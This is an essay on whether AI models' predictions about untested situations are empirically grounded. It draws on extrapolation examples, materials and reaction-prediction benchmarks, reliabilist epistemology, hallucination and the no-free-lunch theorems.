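# Whether AI models' predictions about untested situations are empirically grounded, and how to test this

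## What an untested situation is, and what grounding a prediction in evidence could mean

AI models now predict the outcomes of cases that nobody has observed, such as an experiment no laboratory has run or a future vote. Such a case is an *untested situation* if its outcome appeared neither in the model's training data (the text, images or measurements it learned from) nor in the tests its developers used to assess it. A prediction about it has *empirical grounding* if it rests on evidence about the world. That condition is simple to apply to a thermometer reading, but harder to apply to a model's prediction when there is no measurement to compare it with.

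Suppose a chemist runs a reaction at 20, 40 and 60 degrees Celsius and gets yields of 30, 50 and 70 per cent, the yield being the share of the possible product that actually forms. A model receives these three results and has to predict the yield at 90 degrees. A straight line through the points gains one percentage point per degree and arrives at 100 per cent. But plenty of reactions do worse once they get too hot, and a curve that peaks near 70 degrees can pass through the same three points. With T for the temperature, one such curve is:

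yield = T + 10 − (T − 20)(T − 40)(T − 60) / 2300

The last term is zero at each of the three measured temperatures, so the curve and the line agree exactly there. The curve then peaks at 70 degrees, with a yield of about 73 per cent, and falls to about 54 per cent by 90 degrees. Replacing 2300 with 1500 gives a curve that still fits all three measurements but predicts 30 per cent at 90 degrees, so the three yields alone are not enough to determine the yield at that temperature.

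Something other than the data has to decide between the predictions. General facts help a little. No yield can exceed 100 per cent, so the straight line must fail somewhere above 90 degrees, even if it holds until then. Knowledge of similar reactions would help more. Without either, the prediction depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some ways of extending limited data over others, such as straight lines over curves. This bias matters a good deal in practice. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) cites work in protein engineering where different classes of model varied substantially in how well they performed far from their training data. No bias does best in every conceivable world, which is roughly the content of the no-free-lunch theorem.

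### Inside and outside the data

If the chemist had asked about 50 degrees, the model could have *interpolated*, or estimated a value between conditions it had seen. At 90 degrees it has to *extrapolate*, or predict beyond those conditions. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a model trained on and those in which people use it. Staying accurate despite that difference is called *out-of-distribution generalisation*.

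Models can sometimes extrapolate well, so *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, goes too far when it says that a model that extrapolates is "basically guessing" and that failure is "almost guaranteed". *Geometric Mixture Models for Electrolyte Conductivity Prediction* (2025) reports a case close to the yield problem, using real measurements. The researchers trained several models on the conductivity of electrolytes at or below 320 kelvin (about 47 degrees Celsius) and tested them above it. A plain neural network's predictions correlated with the true values at only 0.43, while a network designed for mixtures of molecules reached 0.84, and the researchers' own design did better still. All the models had the same gap in their training data, so the gap alone cannot explain the plain network's poor result. People also extrapolate across temperature when they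 have a law to rely on. Materials scientists often simulate a substance at high temperatures, where diffusion is faster, and extrapolate to lower ones with the Arrhenius relation, an empirical formula that relates rates to temperature.

The limits of the training data are easy to see with one variable, but not with hundreds. Most new points then fall outside the convex hull of the data (the smallest region without dents that contains all of it), so by that strict definition nearly every prediction is an extrapolation. Xiao and Tadano (2026), in *Materials representations organize transferable supervision for chemical extrapolation*, use a different criterion. A model converts each material into a point in an internal space, and they count a prediction as interpolation if examples with known answers cover that part of the space. By this criterion, novelty is a matter of degree. When they withheld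 every compound containing a given element and tested on those compounds, most models did nearly as well as in ordinary interpolation if the element made up a small fraction of the compound. They generally did worse as the fraction rose.

A test material can contain an element absent from the training data and still resemble that data closely, so such tests are often not hard. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) covers more than 700 tests on materials with chemistry or crystal symmetry absent from training. In most of these tests, the materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. The tests on which models did badly mainly involved materials outside those regions, and on these tests a larger training set or longer training made little difference or even worsened the results.

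The predicted outcome can also be what is new. *Known Unknowns* (2025) distinguishes new kinds of material from property values higher or lower than any in the training data. A new catalyst that gave a 95 per cent yield at 40 degrees would be an example of the second, because the temperature is familiar but the yield is higher than any measured.

### New combinations, new values, new mechanisms

Suppose the chemist has also tried a second solvent, but only at 20 and 40 degrees. Using the second solvent at 60 degrees would be a *new combination of familiar factors*. With either solvent, 90 degrees would be a *value outside the observed range*. A *new mechanism* is a process that played no part in any of the runs, such as the catalyst breaking down above 75 degrees. A question about 90 degrees may involve only a new value, or a new value that triggers a new mechanism, and the wording of the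 question doesn't show which.

The standard statistical terms do not quite capture this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual definitions. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change while the rule linking them to outcomes stays the same, and under *concept shift*, the rule itself changes. If a supplier changes the catalyst without telling anyone, so that 60 degrees no longer gives 70 per cent, that is concept shift, even though every input looks familiar. The catalyst that fails at 75 degrees counts only as covariate shift, because the rule linking temperature to yield already included that failure and no one had tested it, but this is hardly less serious for someone relying on the prediction. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related criticism about systems that learn by trial and error, which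 is that "out-of-distribution" means conditions differ but doesn't specify what changed.

*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) tested three kinds of novelty separately. It used images that vary along known factors and withheld certain combinations of factors, values at regular gaps within the range (interpolation), or all values above a threshold. Accuracy was much lower in all three conditions, including interpolation, than on a randomly chosen test set.

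*Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (Gangloff and Hůla, 2026) draws finer distinctions. The models completed Sudoku-like puzzles on a six-by-six grid, where each puzzle obeyed two to four extra rules from a pool of 49. One model got no information about which rules applied, a second got a description in symbols, and a third got two solved examples. The figures are the percentage of puzzles with every cell correct.

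| What was new in the test | No rule information | Description | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| The combination of rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| A pairing of rules never active together in training | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| A rule, though every pair of its parts had occurred together | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| A rule with some parts that had never occurred together | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

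The models lost almost no accuracy on new combinations of rules as long as those rules had already appeared together in pairs. When they had not, accuracy fell steeply. The bottom row is odd because the model did worse with a correct description of the rules than without one. Gangloff and Hůla suspect that the model had come to rely on the description, since a model that always receives one never has to work out the rules from the grid. When they blanked out the description in half of the training examples, the score in that row rose from 34.6 to 58.8.

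These models are very small, with a little over a million adjustable numbers each. Even their "new" rules consist of familiar parts, so the experiment does not test predictions about a new mechanism. In chemistry, *Challenging reaction prediction models to generalize to novel chemistry* (Bradshaw, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It argues that common benchmarks test reaction predictors on cases much like their training data, while many real uses demand more. It therefore also tests them on reactions published in later years than those in the training set, and on whole classes of reaction absent from that set, which a model would need to handle to help discover a new reaction type.

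### What a language model has to go on

The chemist may well ask a general language model, which has far more data to draw on than three yields. Such a model begins as a huge set of adjustable numbers. In *pretraining*, a computer uses a vast body of text to repeatedly adjust these numbers so that the model assigns a higher probability to the word or word fragment (a *token*) that actually comes next. *Post-training* then turns the model into an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models as training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text, including software code, mathematical data and some users' chats.

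The model has had very little direct contact with the world. It has never run a reaction, but it has processed many chemists' accounts of theirs. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) describes a language model as a model of people's collective picture of the world, as they express it in words. Such second-hand accounts still count as evidence, and most of what a chemist knows about reactions also comes from them. But the accounts are incomplete. If nobody wrote up the runs that failed at 90 degrees, the model can't learn from them.

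The evidence also stops at some point in time. A *training cutoff* is the date after which nothing entered a model's training data. Developers may publish a different date, such as the limit of what the model knows well. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the training data. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how models' knowledge runs out, using multiple-choice questions on financial facts sorted by the month each fact became public. Haiku 4.5's accuracy reached its low plateau in February 2025, the stated limit of its reliable knowledge. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began to decline after November 2025 and reached its plateau only in June 2026, four months after its official cutoff in February.

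A model may already have information about events after its stated training cutoff, which is one form of *leakage*, so those events may not be untested situations for it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, while preference data that developers gathered from users afterward can contain traces of later events.

### Two meanings of grounding

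Even excellent evidence would not make the prediction at 90 degrees certain, whether a model or a chemist made it, so it would be odd to demand certainty from the model. David Hume pointed out in 1739 that inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones seem to assume that the two will be alike. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* presents his argument as a dilemma. Logic alone cannot establish the assumption, because nature could change its course without contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from past experience to the future already relies on it. Hume concluded that people expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them out of habit, because earlier bread did, and philosophers still disagree about whether such inferences have a better basis.

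A prediction can be "grounded in evidence" without being certain. The phrase can mean either that the prediction derives from relevant evidence or that it comes from a process that is reliable for cases of that kind. Neither sense concerns symbol grounding, the question of how words get their meaning.

A prediction isn't derived from evidence just because the evidence was available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes a case from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, in which a lawyer has worked through a complicated argument that shows a client is innocent, but believes it only because of a card reading. Lehrer held that the lawyer's belief could still be knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed because the card reading alone determined the belief. Goldman's view seems better for predictions, since a model's training data may include the right paper while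 its answer comes from a superficial similarity to some other reaction.

A causal link is not enough either. In an example of Alvin Plantinga's, someone sees Sylvia, gets flustered, spills hot tea and comes to believe that their leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia caused the belief but is no evidence for it. This problem is serious for AI models because their training data shape every output, including nonsense. Kevin McCain proposes considering whether the belief would change if someone intervened directly to remove the reason.

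Xiao and Tadano ran a similar intervention on their materials models. For each withheld element, they ranked the other elements by how closely each aligned with it in a pretrained model's internal geometry. For copper, the top six were silver, gold, nickel, mercury, cadmium and palladium. They then removed all compounds of the top six from the training pool, keeping the size of the training set fixed. In the largest database, this raised the average error in predicting formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements) by 100 to 110 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. Removing six elements from further down the ranking changed the error by less than 5 thousandths, so the predictions for unseen chemistry depended on particular, identifiable evidence.

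A process's reliability is how often it gets things right, regardless of how it works inside. *Reliabilism* is the view that this reliability is what justifies a belief, even if the believer can't produce the evidence for it.

Either kind of grounding can occur without the other. The straight-line answer of 100 per cent derives from relevant evidence, since changing any one of the three yields would generally move the line. But if most reactions of this family peak before 90 degrees, drawing a line through the last few measurements is a bad way to predict their yields at that temperature. Now suppose a programmer types 55 into a field by mistake, and the software then gives 55 per cent for every question about 90 degrees, whatever the reaction. If the reactions in this family all happen to yield between 52 and 58 per cent at that temperature, the software is reliable for them, even though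 no measurement influenced its answers.

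## Whether a record of reliability justifies believing a prediction

The software that answers 55 per cent to every question about 90 degrees is accurate to within three percentage points for a whole family of reactions. Most chemists would still stop believing it once they learned how it worked. Since the software's record is excellent, a reliabilist has to explain whether they would be right to stop.

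Alvin Goldman set out the standard version of the view, *process reliabilism*, in 1979. People usually accept a belief as justified if it comes from perception, memory or careful reasoning, and reject it if it comes from wishful thinking or guesswork. Goldman explained this by arguing that the first three tend to produce true beliefs. Since even perfect reasoning can lead to false beliefs if it starts from false premises, he required only that reasoning be *conditionally reliable*, meaning it usually leads to true beliefs when it starts from true ones.

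The word "tend" can refer to a frequency, the share of actual answers that were right, or to a propensity, the share that would be right over some range of cases, including cases that never come up. The software does well by frequency, but its propensity depends on the range. If the range includes reactions that yield 20 or 80 per cent at 90 degrees, the software predicts badly. There is no frequency to measure in an untested situation, so calling a model reliable there has to be a claim about its propensity.

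### Reliabilism for computers

The philosopher Paul Humphreys turned to reliabilism because computer processes are *opaque*, meaning that users cannot know all the steps that matter to how a result came about. Nobody can go through a large computation line by line, as a mathematician can with a proof. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, describes the frequency version of reliabilism that Humphreys adopted. In this version, an instrument's output gives a basis for knowing a fact if it represents the fact accurately and comes from a process with a high proportion of accurate outputs.

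In 2018, Juan M. Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a broader version called *computational reliabilism* to justify belief in the results of computer simulations. They named four sources of reliability: verification and validation; checks that a result holds when the model is changed; a history of successful and failed implementations; and expert knowledge. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán extends the view to machine learning and prefers to understand reliability as a propensity rather than a frequency. On his view, an output is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it. People recognise such an algorithm by *reliability indicators*, which Durán sorts into three types.

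Durán requires more than accuracy because of cases like the neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. On more than 1,850 identity photographs, the network scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. When they shuffled the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original result reflected some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that the network's output could justify calling anyone a criminal, because the network had no connection to anything known about the causes of crime.

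All three types of indicator can be applied to BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that Durán uses as an example. In early 2020 a team led by Peter Richardson used it to search for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, and it identified baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. Nobody had yet established what baricitinib would do in COVID-19 patients, so this was a prediction about an untested situation.

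*Technical performance* covers error rates, validation against known results, and the past record of the programmers' methods. BenevolentAI explores a large network of linked facts with best-first search, which follows the most promising links first. Durán counts this search method's past success in the system's favour.

*Computer-based scientific practice* concerns the knowledge and expertise that went into the system. BenevolentAI's network links diseases, genes and drugs through known biological relationships. It showed, for example, that baricitinib inhibits AAK1, a protein associated with the virus's entry into cells. Durán compares it with an imaginary system that recommends the same drug from patterns in data alone. He argues that researchers should believe the imaginary system's answer only after they have fitted it into what they know about the disease and run some trials.

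In the *social construction of reliability*, other people examine the results through debate, replication and further experiments. Favalli and colleagues objected that baricitinib would weaken the body's antiviral response and could expose some patients to other infections. Richardson's team largely accepted this, and the debate helped settle which patients the recommendation applied to. Durán reports that later testing supported the drug.

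Much of this support came after the prediction. When the team published it, they had the search method's record and the biology, but no trial. Favalli's objection rested on known pharmacology, so critics can usefully scrutinize a prediction before any results arrive. But Durán treats good performance and sound science as insufficient without this wider scrutiny, which means a new prediction can have only part of its justification. He also acknowledges that he gives no weights for the indicators and no rule for cases where they conflict.

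Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its answers matched or came close to those of local doctors. This shows that a record in one country may not carry over to another, although disagreement with doctors doesn't prove that the system was wrong.

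### One model, several reliabilities

In an invented example, a model has correctly answered 900 of 1,000 chemistry questions, but only 25 of the 50 that were about new catalysts. A chemist now asks it about a new catalyst at 90 degrees.

| Questions counted | Number | Right | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chemistry | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Familiar catalysts | 950 | 875 | 92% |
| New catalysts | 50 | 25 | 50% |
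| New catalysts above 80 degrees | 10 | 1 | 10% |

The chemist's question belongs to the classes with rates of 90, 50 and 10 per cent. All three rates are correct, and the same process produces the answer in each case, so the process has no single reliability rate. This is the *generality problem*, which Goldman noticed in 1979. Whether the answer is justified depends on the *reference class*, the set of cases over which someone counts the rate.

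If we always chose the widest class, the answer would count as justified because the model is right 90 per cent of the time, even though it does badly with new catalysts. The narrowest class would contain only the chemist's own question, so the rate would be 100 per cent if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and "justified" would just mean "true". Stefan Buijsman, whom Durán quotes, concludes that reliabilists need a method for choosing the range over which to measure reliability.

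The overall rate also depends on what people ask. If half of all questions were about new catalysts, the same model would be correct about 71 per cent of the time. A developer's reported rate of 90 per cent therefore partly reflects the mix of questions in the test.

Untested situations make this harder. Ten questions about hot reactions with new catalysts are a weak basis for estimating reliability, and a new mechanism may have no track record at all. The chemist has to rely on cases that differ in some way and argue that the difference doesn't matter. The record can't support that argument, because it contains no cases with that difference. Reliabilist defences of human imagination face the same difficulty.

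A good record can mislead. For example, Rich Caruana and colleagues found that models predicting the risk from pneumonia classified patients with asthma as low-risk. Durán explains that this was statistically accurate, but doctors had expected the prediction to reflect the risk under a common standard of care, whereas patients had received different care depending on their medical background. The prediction could therefore be correct for asthma patients who got their usual treatment but badly wrong about what would happen if a hospital used it to send them home.

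### Reliable without any reason to think so

Laurence BonJour raised a different objection in 1980. He imagined Norman, a clairvoyant whose power is completely reliable for certain subjects under normal conditions. Norman has no evidence either way about whether such a power exists or whether he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Process reliabilism seems to count this belief as justified, but BonJour thinks Norman is being irrational, because from his own point of view he has no reason to hold it.

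A model could be in much the same position. Suppose it has learned patterns that make it right about new catalysts 95 per cent of the time, but nobody has checked its accuracy. A chemist who believes its answer and orders a tonne of catalyst is lucky to have chosen a reliable model.

Goldman replied in 1986 that Norman should have wondered why, if he had such a power, he had never come across any sign of it. The chemist could likewise have tried the model on catalysts whose results it had not been given. Some cases don't allow such a check, and Goldman's reply doesn't help much with those.

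A stricter rule, that people must always have a reason to think a source reliable before they trust it, would rule out most of what children learn by looking, since they have no theory of their eyesight. A more moderate position is that people may trust their eyes without an argument but need one for an unfamiliar machine. The philosopher Ernest Sosa draws a related distinction between *animal knowledge*, which needs only a reliable ability, and *reflective knowledge*, which also requires some grasp of why the ability can be trusted.

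Norman's belief is empirically grounded in the reliability sense, but he has no way to tell. Durán calls his own view "externalist" because the indicators of reliability lie outside the algorithm, but people can still access them, since anyone can read a validation study. In *Beyond Transparency*, the published version of the chapter, Durán (2026) even treats the indicators as determining reliability. If believers must possess some indicators, computational reliabilism can reject the untested model as it would reject Norman's belief, but it then requires believers to have reasons, which Goldman's theory was meant not to require.

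### Instruments, experts and opaque models

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, considers three familiar kinds of reason a user could have for believing a model's prediction, and argues that none of them fits deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on such models, but claims that the justification has to be of a new kind.

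The most obvious reason to believe a model's prediction is a record of success, and Duede calls relying on that alone "brute induction". The record of deep learning as a whole doesn't justify belief, because nobody knows how many failed models researchers have thrown away. A single model's score on held-out data is better evidence, but training can produce many models that score equally well and behave differently in use, and the test doesn't show which of them the user has. Real data also often contain more extreme cases than a bell curve would suggest, and these are so varied that a test set will miss some kinds.

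People trust a Geiger counter for another reason. Radiation physically causes an electrical charge in the tube, and will do so whenever the conditions are right. People don't need to understand the mechanism to trust an instrument. Seventeenth-century astronomers, for example, improved their telescopes without an adequate theory of refraction. Duede argues that an opaque network can't be trusted in the same way, even after careful testing, because no direct causal process links its answer to the thing the answer is about. The network is a mathematical function of its input, so Duede also compares it with a computer simulation. People trust a simulation because they know the principles behind its procedure and when those principles apply, but nobody knows this for the rules that a network has learned.

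The contrast with telescopes is slightly overstated, because their reliability in untested situations was also once in doubt. Some of Galileo's critics accepted that his telescope worked on distant buildings but doubted that it worked on the sky, and settling the question took further observation and, later, better optics. But light obeys the same laws in both places, whereas a network's learned function can give almost any output outside the region its training data covered.

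Trust in experts works differently again. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and others reviewed the proof. These facts are reasons to think that good reasons for the theorem exist, and the chain of trust has to end with somebody who has checked the proof. Duede argues that trust in an opaque model can't end this way, because nobody can examine the model's reasons, if it has any.

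This part of the argument is weaker for language models, which can give reasons for their answers. If a model predicts that a catalyst will fail at 80 degrees and cites a known decomposition reaction, a chemist can check the chemistry. If the chemistry is sound, it supports the prediction however the model arrived at it. But the chemist is then relying on the written argument, which may not reflect how the model produced the answer. Duede's objection still applies to predictions that come without a checkable argument.

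### Using a model to find a hypothesis

A model's opacity matters much less if nobody has to believe its output. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) distinguishes using a model to find a hypothesis from using it to justify one, and gives two examples.

Mathematicians suspected that the geometric properties of knots were connected to their algebraic ones. They trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature, from geometric measurements. The network was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for chance, so some connection probably existed. They then measured how much each input affected the result and found three that mattered most. They formed a conjecture from these three, found knots that violated it, revised it and proved a theorem. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so it would be just as good if the network's success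 had been a fluke.

In the other example, researchers divided the Earth's surface into tiles and trained a network to predict which tiles would have aftershocks between one second and one year after a main earthquake. The network scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. When the researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities, three quantities that geophysicists had not considered relevant accounted for nearly all of the variation in the predictions. Support for the improved theory then had to come from its own physics and predictions.

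In both examples the scientists had another way to establish the result. A chemist who can run the reaction at 90 degrees does too, and only needs the model to make good suggestions. But the chemist can't check the prediction first if the experiment is too dangerous or the decision can't wait. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, points out that people already act on predictions they can't check in advance. OpenSnow uses GenCast, an AI weather model, to help backcountry skiers plan their day. The skiers could wait to see whether the forecast comes true, but by then it would be no use to them. Rathkopf concludes that scientists need grounds for partial belief in advance, so the division between discovery and justification can't settle the matter.

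### Rare errors and unnoticed errors

Humphreys himself came to doubt that a high success rate is enough. He points to *statistically insignificant but serious errors*, or SIS-errors, which egregiously misrepresent the facts but are too few to shift the measured reliability. Durán gives the example of a face-recognition system that has always identified the right suspect and then misidentifies an innocent person as the suspect. Humphreys thinks that even one such error can be grounds for no longer calling the system reliable.

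Durán also discusses the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. About 37 seconds after launch, its guidance software tried to store a number for horizontal velocity in a space that was too small. The rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself. Engineers had taken the software from Ariane 4, where it had always worked. Ariane 5 flew differently, and nobody had properly checked that the old code could handle the new values. Judged by how often it had worked, the software was reliable until it failed, but all its successful flights had been on Ariane 4.

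Durán's defence of reliabilism has four parts. People should run the algorithm again under similar conditions, because an error that recurs is probably systematic, while one that doesn't may be bad luck. If conditions have changed, as when people started wearing masks in front of face-recognition cameras, they should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the system. They must accept a better reliability indicator if it undermines the old one. And a community of experts should examine critical outputs and may overrule the other indicators. Durán's example is NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of drug misuse and wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name.

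Three of these measures usually start after somebody notices an error, so they are better for repairing trust than for deciding whether to trust a new prediction. Suspending trust when conditions change can work in advance, but only if people recognise the change. The engineers knew they had built a new rocket but still missed what mattered. A chemist may not know that a catalyst breaks down above 75 degrees. Running the model again wouldn't help either, because it can give the same wrong answer every time.

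The seriousness of an error may also bear on whether to act on a prediction, rather than on whether believing it is justified. A forecasting method that is right 99 times in 100 can justify believing that a rocket will fly without justifying launching it with people on board. On this view, the decision to launch depends on both the method's reliability and the harm an error would do. Durán comes close to this view when he suggests that how serious an error is depends on the context.

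Rathkopf worries about errors that nobody notices. A generative model can *hallucinate*, producing something plausible but wrong that it didn't simply inherit from its training data. Anyone can see that a hand with six fingers is wrong, but at the edge of scientific knowledge there is much less to compare an output with, so errors are hardest to detect where people most want predictions. Rathkopf calls a hallucination *corrosive* if it changes the conclusions people draw, it isn't a deliberate simplification, and there is no known way to predict when it is likely.

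One way to reduce hallucinations is to discard outputs that look unlike the training data. Aithal and colleagues tried a version of this on artificial data and removed 95 per cent of hallucinations while keeping most good outputs. Rathkopf objects that a real discovery may also look unlike the training data, so the filter would discard the most interesting results.

Rathkopf recommends two other measures. Developers can build established theory into training, and they can have the model flag the parts of its output that are likely to be wrong. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, and high scores have matched later experiments well. GenCast produces many forecasts from different random starting points, and where they disagree, forecasters know to be careful. The amount of disagreement has closely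 matched the size of its actual errors. (Rathkopf also credits AlphaFold 3 with training penalties for physically impossible structures. That describes AlphaFold 2 better, since the developers of AlphaFold 3 reported that their new design let them drop such penalties.)

These measures give users more information than a success rate alone. But we know how reliable the scores are only from cases where someone eventually learned the answer, so using them in a new kind of case is another extrapolation. Agreement between runs can also mislead, because if no training example included a catalyst that breaks down, a hundred runs could all miss the breakdown.

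### Whether success shows that a model has captured truths

Users would have better reason to trust a model with new catalysts if it had learned how catalysts work. Its success might show that it has, and philosophers have long asked whether the success of scientific theories shows something similar. Hilary Putnam wrote that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets out this *no-miracles argument* in steps. Scientific theories make accurate new predictions, which would be miraculous if the theories were far from the truth. The better explanation is that they are approximately true and that the things they describe exist.

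In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) apply the argument to AI. Systems such as AlphaFold 2 also predict remarkably well, although their developers used data and statistical methods where scientists would traditionally start from an explicit theory. The paper argues that such systems may accurately represent critical aspects of the world, and that if the standard no-miracles argument is sound, so is one for AI. However, many philosophers reject the standard argument. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well even though it wrongly put the Earth at the centre.

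*Machine Learning and the Future of Realism* (Hooker and Hooker, 2017) draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes a network's outputs as "naked predictions", numbers with no account of what exists in the world. If such predictions succeed, then success doesn't require a true picture of the world, and realism loses its best argument. Others take positions in between. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) holds that these models represent their targets, but in a highly idealised way. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (Kieval, 2026) argues that a generic network falls short of scientific representation, and that building theory into its design can make up for this.

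A model's success can often be explained by a shortcut that works in both the training cases and the test cases. One well-known classifier told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. It could do well on any test where only the wolves stood in snow, and its success there would be unsurprising. The no-miracles argument therefore has to rest on successes that such a shortcut can't explain.

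Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, doubt that models make many predictions in the strict sense. Philosophers distinguish *prediction* from *accommodation*, in which someone builds a theory to fit a known fact. General relativity's account of how the Sun bends starlight was impressive because nobody had adjusted the theory to produce it. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that training selects a model for its fit to certain patterns, so a correct answer on a new input that contains the same patterns is closer to accommodation.

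They illustrate this with a network that detects breast cancer in images of lymph-node tissue. They trained it on slides from one Dutch hospital, and it scored 0.98 on new slides from the same hospital (0.5 is chance). On slides from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its tissue differently, it scored 0.94. The second test used 34,904 image patches, but they came from only ten slides, so they cover less variety than you'd expect from so many patches. The small drop makes it unlikely that the network relied mainly on the first hospital's stain. It had learned something that also worked at the second hospital, and the simplest explanation is that it learned something about what cancer looks like.

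This is good evidence about a third hospital with another stain, but much weaker evidence about a type of cancer that looks different under the microscope. The no-miracles argument doesn't show how widely the pattern a model has learned applies, and a real pattern can fail to extend quite as far as the case someone is asking about.

### Whether a generated output is new evidence

Suppose the model predicts a yield of 55 per cent at 90 degrees. On a common definition, evidence for a claim is anything that should raise its probability, and a prediction from a fairly good model easily meets that standard. But a colleague's hunch meets it too, and the chemist would not plot a hunch as a data point. Meeting this definition is therefore not enough to justify recording the prediction as a fourth data point beside the three measured yields.

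The problem is harder in archaeology. IberianVoxel is a generative model that reconstructs broken pots from ancient Iberia in 3D. Archaeologists judged its reconstructions good to very good. If the shape of a missing rim would show where the pot was made, can a generated rim support a claim about ancient trade, or is it only a hypothesis that needs evidence?

Philosophers had already argued about this for computer simulations. On the sceptical view, a simulation only works out the consequences of scientists' assumptions, so it can't add evidence the way an observation does. Wendy Parker takes the middle position that a simulation result can be *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence that other evidence for a claim exists. Her view fits the chemist's case, because the model's prediction of 55 per cent is a sign that its training data contain results that point to a yield of about 55 per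 cent. This can be new information to a chemist who hasn't read those papers.

A stronger view is that a model's output can be new evidence, which defenders of this view call *synthetic evidence*. Nobody gave IberianVoxel equations for the shape of Iberian pots, so it had to learn regularities from examples, and some of those regularities may be too subtle for people to find. If so, its output could be new even to an expert who had studied every pot in the training set, because the expert couldn't have drawn the same inference. Defenders expect researchers to interpret synthetic evidence as they would any other source, and don't think it should end an inquiry.

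The expert may well learn something in this way. But if the potter had made an unusual rim, the excavated piece would show it, whereas the generated rim would look the same unless the surviving fragments carried some trace of the difference. Similarly, the model would still predict 55 per cent if this catalyst happened to break down at 75 degrees and nothing in the model's data or the question hinted at it.

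People can also count the same evidence twice. If the chemist finds three papers that suggest a yield of about 55 per cent and then asks a model that learned from the same three papers, the model's agreement adds very little evidence. Someone who treats it as an independent result will be too confident. The risk grows if people publish model-generated predictions without labelling them, because later models can then learn from them as if they were experimental results.

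## What mathematics says about generalising to new conditions

A model's record of correctly predicting yields at 60 degrees can't show that it will be right at 90. Several theorems describe the assumptions that a prediction at 90 degrees depends on, but none of them can be used to calculate the yield itself.

### No learner does best everywhere

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved the *no-free-lunch theorem* for learning from examples. All learning methods are equally accurate on unseen cases when averaged over every possible way those cases could turn out. For yes-or-no questions, they are right half the time on average, the same as guessing.

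*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds and none was tasty. The other two can turn out in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one of the four, one right in two of them, and neither right in the last. Across the four, a learner that always predicts the opposite of what it has seen therefore does as well as one that predicts more of the same.

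Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation, which picks the model that did best on data held back from training, would then have no more formal justification than picking the model that did worst. (Wolpert did not claim that they work equally well in practice.)

This conclusion depends on the very strong assumption that every possible outcome has the same weight. Under that assumption, six bowls carry no information about the seventh, so learning is impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert never justified the assumption. They defend the weaker claim that any method predicting from data alone will do badly in some situation where another method would do well. So a method that succeeds on new cases must have an inductive bias that fits the world.

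Wolpert's own formula supports the same point. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that a learner's performance depends on how well two lists match, each with an entry for every rule the world might follow. Roughly, one list gives the probability of each rule and the other reflects the learner's bias. The lists' inner product, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results, measures the match.

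*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) cites a proof that preferring simple rules is enough for learning when the data follow simple rules. But the simplest rule that fits the chemist's three yields is a straight line, which is wrong for any reaction whose yield peaks before 90 degrees.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that many standard algorithms take both data and a set of candidate rules that the user chooses. Learning theory can then guarantee that, with enough data, the algorithm will probably pick one of the better candidates. If the chemist allows only curves with a single peak, the guarantee covers only the choice among those curves, and the chemist has to rely on chemistry to judge whether the true curve has a single peak.

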